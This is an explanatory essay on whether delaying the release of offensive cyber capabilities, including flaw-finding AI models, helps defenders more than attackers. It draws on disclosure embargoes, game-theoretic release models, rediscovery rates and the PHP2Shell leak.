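# When delaying an offensive capability helps defenders more than attackers

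## What does it mean to say that a delay favours defenders?

An offensive capability is a weapon, technique, finding or AI model that makes attacks possible, easier or more effective. People who hold one often wait before sharing or publishing it, usually saying that defenders need time to prepare. Attackers can use the same time, so a delay favours defenders only if it slows attackers more than it slows protection. Most debate about such delays has concerned software flaws, but it became pressing for AI in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to selected defenders but not to the public.

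Attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge or tools, which makes it harder to say whom a delay favours. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. A burglar who rented a room there could use the method. The landlord needed the same knowledge to learn that the locks were weak, but it helped the landlord less, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Similarly, a programmer who wants to repair a software flaw has to know where it is and what triggers it, and so does an intruder who wants to exploit it. An AI model that searches code for flaws can help either of them, which is why AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls such abilities "dual use".

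Attackers and defenders both need the knowledge, but they do not necessarily gain equally from it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire, which started from a contradiction between two professions. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. To resolve this, Swire estimated how much each disclosure tells attackers that they would not have found out anyway, and how much it improves the defence. Secrecy protects a minefield fairly well because an attacker gets few tries at it, but it protects mass-market software badly because an attacker can get a copy and probe it repeatedly with little effort.

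### The life of a software flaw

Suppose a hospital's records system relies on a small open-source program, whose code anyone may read and reuse, to unpack compressed files. Each compressed file begins with a number for how much memory its contents will need. Years ago, a programmer forgot to make the program check this number. Anyone who sends in a file with a false number can make the program write beyond the memory it has set aside, and a skilled sender can use this to run commands on the hospital's computer. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, also lists bad design decisions and careless settings as causes of vulnerabilities.

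On day 0 a security researcher notices the missing check and builds a file that takes advantage of it. The file is an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack. An exploit does not have to do harm. CERT/CC notes that some only demonstrate that the flaw exists, and researchers sometimes attach one to their report as proof.

If a criminal had found the flaw first, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before a fix exists. But definitions vary. Anthropic applies the term to any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic repair methods, applies it to any flaw that still lacks a patch. CERT/CC prefers to avoid the term. The difference matters when someone announces thousands of zero-days, because under the broader definitions a friendly researcher may be the only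 person who knows about them.

The researcher in the example writes privately to the program's maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after the open-source code. They agree to an embargo, meaning that neither will discuss the flaw publicly until a set date. Telling a program's makers first and publishing only after an agreed period is called coordinated disclosure. The period is usually 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). The deadline has to give the makers enough time to write a repair, but not so much that they put it off. However, *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a research review, finds that departures from this procedure are common and that news of a flaw sometimes comes out before the repair.

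The maintainer now writes a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, in private. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains that an attacker who sees someone testing a patch in public may work out the flaw and exploit it first. However, working in private means that fewer people can check the patch, and it may fail to fix the problem. The maintainer may also warn a few companies that run the program for many customers, so that they can install the patch quickly. However, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner agencies, warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

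On day 57 the maintainer puts the corrected code on the project's public site, and on day 60 the finished update goes out to users with a notice explaining the flaw. Those three days are the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users receiving it. During the gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and use the changed lines to find the missing check. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit from there can attack from day 59, one day before the update.

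The hospital is still not safe on day 60. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances, the individual copies that people run, and the maintainer has repaired only the product. The hospital's technicians still have to learn of the patch, find the machines that need it, decide how urgent it is, test it, install it and check that it worked, the steps set out in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025). Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days for this stage. At that pace the hospital finishes on day 123. Its exposure window, the time between the moment attackers can strike and the moment the target is protected, has lasted 64 days, all after the embargo had given the maintainer time to repair the product.

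Real flaws do not always go through these steps in this order. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes a flaw's history using six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have installed it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. A company that runs its own software as a web service can install a fix as soon as it is ready, before the public learns of the flaw. Another event, when someone first has a working exploit, rarely leaves a trace because attackers have good reason to keep it secret.

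The public record is incomplete even for the visible events. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them but found a dated patch for only 15.7%. In 366 cases they could tell whether the evidence of exploitation or the evidence of a patch came first. The patch came later in 59 of these, by a median of 7.6 days. The other 307 cases don't reliably show that a patch preceded the first attack, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, and the first attack may have come long before.

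### Three kinds of delay

People use the word "delay" for three different decisions, and they often borrow an argument for one of them to defend another.

If the holder of a capability withholds it from everyone, defenders go without it as well as attackers. Landolt and colleagues model an AI company's choice of release date as a game in which the company moves first and a defender and an attacker then race each other. In this game, withholding a model from everyone gives the defender no lead, because both sides keep using the previous generation of tools. Defenders can still use the time for general preparation, but without the new tool. Halting the research goes further, because then not even the developer gets the capability. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their work on breaking encryption in December 2026 after a request from the US government, according to press reports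 described in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Giving the capability to defenders first is a different policy, a form of staged release. It aims at a head start, a period in which defenders can use the capability and attackers cannot. In Landolt and colleagues' game, only this policy opens a gap between the two sides, but the game assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind for exactly as long as the company chooses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption and argues that the chosen defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent elsewhere and before the general release. If early access ends before that work is finished, whatever remains unprotected may be no better off.

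Keeping a finding unpublished is different again, because other people can discover the same fact. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They also said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Withholding the findings holds back people who would have learned of them from a paper, but not people who can do the mathematics themselves. The chance that one of those people will find the weaknesses independently is the risk of rediscovery.

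Coordinated disclosure combines two of these decisions, since the finder keeps the flaw from the public while reporting it to the one person able to repair it. That combination is not possible in every field. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of borrowing this idea from software security. The maker of a faulty program can often write a complete repair within weeks and send it to users over the internet, but fake news has no maintainer who could receive a private report.

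### The argument for waiting and the objection to it

The case for waiting is that protecting a system usually takes longer than attacking it. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. If both start on the same day with the same tools, the attacker will probably finish first, so defenders need a compensating advantage, which a delay might provide. Anthropic and OpenAI say they probe cryptography before releasing their models because early discovery "gives defenders time to act". In August 2026 the two companies and more than 100 others signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) includes the phrase "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses".

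The objection is that attackers get the same extra time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser raised it that December about research on codes, and the joint statement cites her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Commey goes further, arguing that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the model, train an imitation on its answers, buy access through a middleman or turn to a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer maintainer can seldom do any of this. In such cases, the delay slows defenders for longer than it slows the most capable attackers.

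Commey is right not to conclude that release is therefore better, because attackers differ. Those with few skills and little money have hardly any other way to get the capability, so release would give them nearly its full benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly describe the people who gain most from a publication as able enough to apply the knowledge but not able enough to have discovered it.

An older measurement by Bilge and Dumitraş, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, supports both sides. In data from 11 million computers, Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, so the public's ignorance of the flaws did not hinder those attackers. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times, so not knowing about the flaws had been holding back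 many other people. The sample is small and contains only flaws that somebody was already attacking, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a secret flaw stays secret.

### Four conditions

So the claim and the objection can both be true of the same delay, and the useful question is how far it moves each side. A delay that sets attackers back by 90 days and protection by 30 shortens the exposure window by 60; swap the two numbers and it lengthens the window by as much. For software flaws, Landolt and colleagues name three things that coordinated disclosure needs in order to work. Adversaries must not know the flaw already, the patch must come before anyone rediscovers it, and turning the published patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to update. Weapons, viruses and AI models call for a more general list. A delay can be expected to favour defenders when four conditions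 hold:

1. Attackers are excluded, which means that they cannot steal, buy, build or rediscover the capability while the delay lasts.
2. Attackers gain less from the wait than defenders do.
3. Defenders can act together, so that the people who know of the danger, the people who can repair it and the people who must install the repair all do their part in time.
4. A defence is ready to install, or will be before the delay ends.

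## When does extra time change who wins?

All four conditions concern two dates: when attackers can first strike and when protection is in place. A delay can move either date, but its announced length does not reliably indicate how far.

### Two dates and a delay

Call the attackers' date *A* and the date of protection *P*, both counted in months. The exposure window lasts *P* − *A* months, or zero if *P* comes first. Suppose a delay moves the attackers' date by *a* months and the date of protection by *p* months. The exposure window becomes (*P* + *p*) − (*A* + *a*), a change of *p* − *a*. So the delay helps when *a* is larger than *p* and does harm when *p* is larger. If a company holds a capability back for a year but attackers find another supplier in two weeks, the delay sets them back by only two weeks.

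In this invented example, who wins depends on who has to wait. Attackers need 1 month with a new capability before they can strike, and defenders need 7 months to protect themselves. The table compares immediate release to everyone with five kinds of delay.

| What happens | Attackers can strike from month | Protection in place at month | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the capability at month 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
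| Defenders get it at month 0, everyone else at month 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The same, but a rival supplies attackers at month 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone waits until month 6, and defenders need the capability to prepare | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| The same, but a rival supplies attackers alone at month 3 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Everyone waits until month 6, and defenders can prepare without the capability | 7 | 7 | 0 |

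A six-month head start for defenders delays only attackers, which eliminates the exposure. If a rival developer supplies attackers at month 3, defenders lose half of the benefit. They are still better off than with no head start, because nothing has delayed their own work.

Delaying access for everyone is riskier. Suppose defenders need the capability to prepare, as they would with an AI model that finds flaws in their code. A six-month delay then moves both the date attackers can start and the date defenders finish preparing, so the same six months of exposure happen later. If a rival supplies only attackers at month 3, the policy is worse than no delay, because attackers start while defenders are still waiting for access at month 6. If the rival supplied both sides at month 3, the exposure would again last six months.

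Defenders who can prepare without the capability are in a much better position. A bank that learns that attackers will be able to break its encryption may be able to switch to another method without seeing the attack. If the bank is warned at the start of the delay, delaying the capability for everyone helps it as much as a head start would.

Commey proves a more general version of the point about rivals. Suppose each side has a constant chance per month of finding a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Attackers then get more use out of the capability than defenders, on average, if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. If instead attackers needed five years on average to find a substitute and defenders needed eight months, then after one year an immediate release would have added about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

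### Slow defenders and late starters

Slow defenders still gain from a head start. An organisation that needs 12 months to protect itself would be exposed for 11 months after an immediate release to everyone, but for only 5 months with the six-month head start. This 6-month reduction is the same as for the organisation that needed 7 months. An organisation that needs 3 months avoids only 2 months of exposure, because that is all it would have faced after an immediate release.

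Defenders lose one month of a head start's benefit for each month they wait to begin. If the 7-month organisation leaves the capability unused until everyone else gets it at month 6, it finishes at month 13. Attackers can strike from month 7, so the organisation is exposed for six months, the same as with no head start. When defenders are still exposed at the end of a head start, it therefore matters whether they worked throughout or started late. The head start helped those who worked throughout, even though they didn't finish.

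In practice nobody knows these dates beforehand, so Commey treats them as random. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders complete their protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers' substitute and the general release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would hardly help, because the attackers almost always have their substitute within the first year. With Commey's baseline values, defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time by the same formula. Both sets of values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the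 real ones.

On average, Commey's all-or-nothing test is fair to slow defenders, even though it doesn't count the months saved by those who still miss the deadline. If attackers can strike as soon as they have the capability, the head start in the 11% case cuts about 2.6 months from an average exposure of 24 months, which is also 11%. The two measures agree because Commey assumes that each rate stays constant over time.

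Both measures treat every month of exposure as equally harmful. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers of each unpatched flaw as a branching process, a population in which each member produces a random number of new members. If that population tends to grow, the last months of a long window are the worst, so a head start that removes only some of those months can prevent much of the damage. The paper also covers attackers who eventually lose interest, which makes the last months matter less.

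### Swire's two-by-two model

The race rule takes the two dates as given, and two older frameworks help explain what determines them. Peter Swire's 2004 model rates how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, each as high or low, which gives four cases.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
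| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publication is clearly right in the open-source case, and secrecy is clearly right in the military case. In the public domain, neither choice changes much. Information sharing is the difficult case because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. Swire's abstract, which David Farber circulated in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* (2004), gives the example of the FBI and the CIA telling each other what they know. A capability that helps both sides a lot belongs in the same category, where the natural policy is to tell only some people.

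An earlier draft by Swire, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why some secrets lose their value faster than others. A house owner digs a pit in the path, puts a sharpened stake in it and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives or watches can warn others, who then walk around it. A hidden camera stays secret longer because a burglar can come and go without learning that it was there. The owner can also fill in old pits and dig new ones at random, so that knowledge from earlier visits doesn't help trespassers avoid them.

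Secrecy delays attackers only until they discover the secret through trial and error. Software makers can rarely replace a hidden defense once attackers have discovered it, because the same program runs on millions of machines.

Swire then asks who would receive the information. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the 2004 article, secrecy suits armies partly because they can reliably identify their own people and have a chain of command to put better defences in place. Disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching hostile ones, and when nobody can order them to act. Similarly, a developer can give a head start only to defenders it can identify, and the head start shortens the exposure only if those defenders, or people who act on their advice, control the systems at risk.

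Swire's model ranks effects as high or low without attaching numbers, a weakness the security blog Shostack + Friends (2004) pointed out when his draft appeared. The blog questioned whether one of the model's variables, how much an attacker learns from each attack, could be estimated as easily as Swire supposed. This is a serious problem for anyone planning a delay, because a planner who underestimates how fast attackers learn will expect the secret to last longer than it will.

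### Why conclusions about software may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss what makes each effect large or small. Most of their factors correspond to a number in the example of the 1-month attackers and the 7-month defenders.

How far a delay moves the attackers' date, 1 month in the example, depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another. It also matters whether attackers can use what they get. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, equipment and further skills.

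The effect of the 7 months also depends on defenders. Like attackers, they may already have had the knowledge or be unable to apply it. If they do learn something new, the result depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether an effective one exists. The solution must then reach everyone who needs it. A website owner can change the site's code centrally, but installing new locks requires thousands of building owners to act.

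Shevlane and Dafoe make one exception that conflicts with the race rule. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. In the worked example, however, the rival at month 3 changes the result from no exposure to three months of exposure. Anyone estimating the effect of a single delay has to count the rival, but there is good reason to leave rivals out of a rule for all developers, because otherwise each developer could point to the others and nobody would wait.

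The framework explains why openness has worked fairly well for software flaws. Patches are usually quick to write and distribute, and attackers are quite likely to find a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret for long gains little. People in other fields have borrowed this conclusion without checking that the same facts hold there. During OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by pointing out that delays for software flaws often last about one month.

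That comparison assumes that defenders need about as much time to deal with machine-written text as with a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe give several reasons to doubt such assumptions. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so publishing how to make a comparable virus might help attackers without leading to any protection. Drones can approach an oil plant from many directions and hit many points, and nobody had a cheap defence when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020. By then, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. A detector might catch such calls, but it would have to monitor ordinary conversations, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors.

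Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would hardly have helped either protect its own, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bunker. P never arrives in this case, so no delay can make the exposure window end sooner. Secrecy may still be worth having, because a country can't use a weapon it hasn't yet built, but the argument that secrecy gives defenders time to prepare doesn't apply.

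Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking largely of systems that imitate people. An AI model that finds software flaws is a mixed case. The flaws it finds are ordinary ones that programmers can usually repair, which favours defenders. But whoever has the model can find a great many flaws, and repairing them takes people and time.

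### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues quantify this mixed case with a game. An AI lab first chooses its release policy, then a defender and an attacker compete over one, two or three software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week.

The defender must complete four steps: finding the flaw, writing a patch, testing it and shipping it. The attacker needs only two, finding the flaw and writing an exploit, and can then strike every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit from it without having found the flaw. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on the AI model that side is using, except that shipping a finished patch always succeeds. After a failure, the side tries again or does something else.

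Users then install the patch gradually. Landolt and colleagues derive a rate of about one ninth of users per week from the industry average of 63 days, so everyone has the patch after nine weeks. One week's attack on a flaw does one unit of damage when nobody has installed the patch, and two thirds of a unit three weeks after the patch ships. The new AI model speeds up finding the flaw and writing and testing the patch, but it doesn't make users install the patch sooner.

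The table gives the chance that one week's attempt succeeds with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and with its successor in the game, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Step | Who takes it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
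| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The lab can release the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some number of weeks early, or withhold it from both for the whole game. A rough calculation shows how each policy affects a single flaw. A step with a 0.31 chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average, and adding up the steps gives an average total time for each side.

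If both sides get Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about 7.1 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10.2, three weeks too late. If neither gets it, both are slower, at about 11.7 and 13.2 weeks, and the attacker still comes first. Of the three policies, only a head start, where the defender alone has the model, puts the patch first, with the patch shipping after 10.2 weeks and the exploit ready after 11.7.

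The full game is more complicated because it has two flaws, and each side must also choose which one to work on. Landolt and colleagues solve it by backward induction. They find the best moves for every possible situation in the last week, use those to find the best moves for the week before, and continue back to the start. They then calculate defender welfare under each policy by starting at zero and subtracting the expected damage and a small penalty for the defender's own work, so values closer to zero are better. The lab chooses the policy with the highest welfare after subtracting a penalty for each week that it keeps the model from the attacker.

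Giving both sides better models barely helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, defender welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attack frequency (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Attacks and patches both start sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place.

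A capability gap between the two sides makes much more difference. When the defender uses Mythos Preview and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47 and attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The welfare improvement is equivalent to avoiding a little under four weeks of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw.

In the version with two flaws, the lab's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give it to the defender 24 weeks early. This improves welfare by 3.48 compared with releasing it to both sides immediately. That is nearly all of the 3.75 difference between −13.22 and −9.47, so waiting longer would lose more welfare than it gained.

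### How much the 168 days depend on the assumptions

The game could hardly have shown that a head start harms the defender. The defender gets the new model immediately under either a head start or a general release, so the only difference is that a head start makes the attacker wait. An attacker with a better model can always choose to do less with it, so making the attacker wait cannot reduce the defender's welfare. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their rates determine the size of the protective gap, not whether it protects. The informative results are therefore the size of the benefit and the finding that equal upgrades help the defender so little.

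That second finding depends on success rates that nobody has observed. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having the language model GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The personas read benchmark results and the developers' own reports on the models, then estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. Because one model played all five, the personas are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rates are right.

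The rates also suggest that the defender's extra steps, which Landolt and colleagues use to explain the Red Queen's race, are only part of the reason the attacker leads. At the rates for GPT-4o, the defender has the same number of steps as with Mythos Preview but still finishes first, shipping a patch after about 35 weeks on average, while the attacker takes about 39 to produce an exploit. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit in a week rises from 0.04 to 0.26, more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch a little more than triple. So the attacker's lead comes partly from the personas' judgement that AI has improved faster at writing exploits. If a future model improved more at writing and testing patches, releasing it to both sides might help the defender.

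Earlier work gives that judgement some support. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used simpler mathematical models and found that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders. They also found that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Landolt and colleagues keep the speed of installation fixed when they compare policies, so defenders in their game cannot use a head start to shorten the nine weeks. However, they find that attackers would stop building exploits from patches if all users updated within about two weeks.

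In a broader survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) is less certain that attackers have the advantage. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. Two of the arguments for defenders are that attacks take time and that defenders can watch their own networks. In the game, an attacker with a working exploit can do damage the next week, but real intruders still have to choose a target, get in and avoid detection, and a defender may stop them on the way.

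Landolt and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their defender is too strong because it can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders cannot. Their attacker wants only to do damage and pays nothing to attack, so the model overstates the harm. They also had no public data on what a week of delay costs a lab. After trying a range of values, they set the charge at 0.05 units per week, where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. A higher charge shortens the window, so the 168-day result depends partly on that choice. They caution that the model identifies a release strategy, not a precise duration.

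They tested how much the uncertainty in the success rates matters. For each of four successive model releases, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of the personas' estimates and solved the game again with one flaw. A head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The recommendation therefore holds despite disagreement among the personas, but this test wouldn't reveal an error that all five share or an error in the rules of the game.

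The best window for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 weeks with two. The game includes at most three flaws because the calculations for larger numbers quickly become too big to solve. Mozilla, however, fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with early access to Mythos Preview. Nobody can infer how long a defender with hundreds of flaws would need from the difference between one and two, but the small game probably understates the problem of having more repairs than people to make them.

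*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* both address that problem.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation as a network of systems with limited capacity for repairs. When flaws arrive faster than staff can handle them, staff also get worse at picking out the urgent ones, and an intruder who gets into one system can move on to others. Finding flaws faster is therefore not enough to protect the organisation. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. An AI model that speeds up only the finding may give defenders a longer list of flaws without protecting them much sooner.

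The game also has a single defender, who gets the new model and protects everyone. A real lab has to choose who gets early access, and the organisations it leaves out get no head start. Commey's model includes this and the wider benefits of release, and its results are less favourable to head starts. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, giving defenders early access was the best policy in 31.3%, while immediately publishing a downloadable model with safeguards was best in 43.6%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities, but they show that the strong preference for a head start in Landolt and colleagues' game depends on what the game leaves out.

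Unlike Commey's model, the one by Landolt and colleagues gives the attacker no way to get the new AI model early, which is its most important omission. Landolt and colleagues also leave competition between labs for future work. Their 168-day figure therefore depends on nobody stealing or copying the AI model in that time, and on no rival supplying attackers with one as good.

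## Can a dangerous finding be kept from attackers?

For their 168-day head start, Landolt and colleagues assume that a lab decides when attackers get its new AI model. Someone who holds a finding, such as a flaw in a program or a weakness in an encryption method, has less control over when attackers learn of it. Another person may discover it independently, someone who knows the secret may let it slip, or attackers may work it out from the repair. Any of these can let attackers strike sooner without speeding up protection.

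### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two American research teams published estimates of how often a software flaw found by one party is also found by another. Much of the interest in this question came from a dispute over whether spy agencies should keep flaws secret for their own use. If nobody else was likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret would put the public at little risk.

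For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years. They checked whether anyone outside the group had since made the underlying flaws public. Outsiders typically did so for about 5.7% of the flaws within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. Flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public.

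Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). Of the more than 4,300 flaws they collected in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, 15% to 20% were reported again by someone else within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

The two teams counted different things. Ablon and Bogart recorded a match only when a flaw became public, so they missed any second finder who also kept quiet. A skilled team had chosen to build exploits for the flaws they studied, and other people may have found those flaws harder to spot. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs whose makers often pay for reports, so many people were searching the same code, sometimes with the same automatic tools. But the team could count a second finder only if that person reported the flaw, which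 a criminal would not do.

In the two studies, the estimated risk of rediscovery during a typical 90-day embargo ranges from under 1% to 20%, depending on the program and who is searching it.

### What changes when AI does the searching

Those estimates come from a time when finding serious flaws took rare human skill. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues that this skill is no longer scarce, because anyone can now run a language model that finds flaws about as well as almost any security researcher. Attackers therefore don't need to read a report to learn of a flaw. Valsorda concludes that confidentiality and embargoes matter much less than they did, and that the hard part for both attackers and defenders is working out which of a model's findings are real.

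Different AI models may not find the same flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the security company Echo in which three models mostly found different ones. Echo had GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. It then removed repeats, false alarms and problems that an attacker could not reach, which reduced the models' 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

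Only one issue appears on all three lists, but that count makes secrets look safer than they are. Someone keeping a flaw secret needs to know whether even one other party has found it. The three models' lists contain 143 entries, and 43 of them also appear on at least one other list. So an issue found by one model had, on average, a 30% chance of turning up in at least one of the other two searches. The 2017 rates, by comparison, covered a whole year of searching by everybody.

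The number of searchers therefore matters a great deal. In Echo's data, any one other model had found the same issue about 16% of the time on average. If each further search independently had that chance, at least one of ten more searches would find the issue 83% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws are hard for every model and repeated searches with one model are likely to overlap.

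Echo's results are also limited because they cover potential issues, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real flaw, so the overlap among real flaws may be higher. Echo also has a commercial interest in how people see the problem. So does Contrast Security, whose report found that AI security tools agreed on 5% of findings, according to *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026).

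Duplicate reports do occur, at least in heavily searched programs. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, whose code is among the most closely examined in the world. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) lists duplicate reports among the project's problems and notes that more than one person runs the same tools. He gives no duplicate rate, but his explanation fits the high rates that Herr and colleagues found in popular software.

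Valsorda is probably right that attackers with AI will find some flaws, but a particular flaw may still stay secret for a while, and an embargo can protect only the secrecy of the flaw it covers. Low overlap between the flaws that different models find also makes it harder to clear a program of flaws, because an attacker with a different model may find the ones that the defender's model missed.

### A leak before the repair

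In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, became public before the fix. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported them after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

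The PHP team scheduled emergency fixes for 10 am New York time on October 21. Posts collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) show that rumours spread before then that exploits had leaked and probably worked even on very old versions of PHP. When someone suggested a stopgap, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that only an upgrade would help and added, "I sadly know too much." Attackers could learn from even this guarded answer that the stopgap would not stop them.

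Website owners now knew they were in danger but had no fix to install. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites instead, according to Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

The fixes for four PHP release lines came out on October 21. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected package and how to tell that it had installed. Many servers were running outdated versions.

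Amazon, which runs decoy servers to attract intruders, identified an October 17 attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, four days before the fixes were released. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, published a day later, Arghire (2026) reported that "mass activity" began shortly after the fixes came out.

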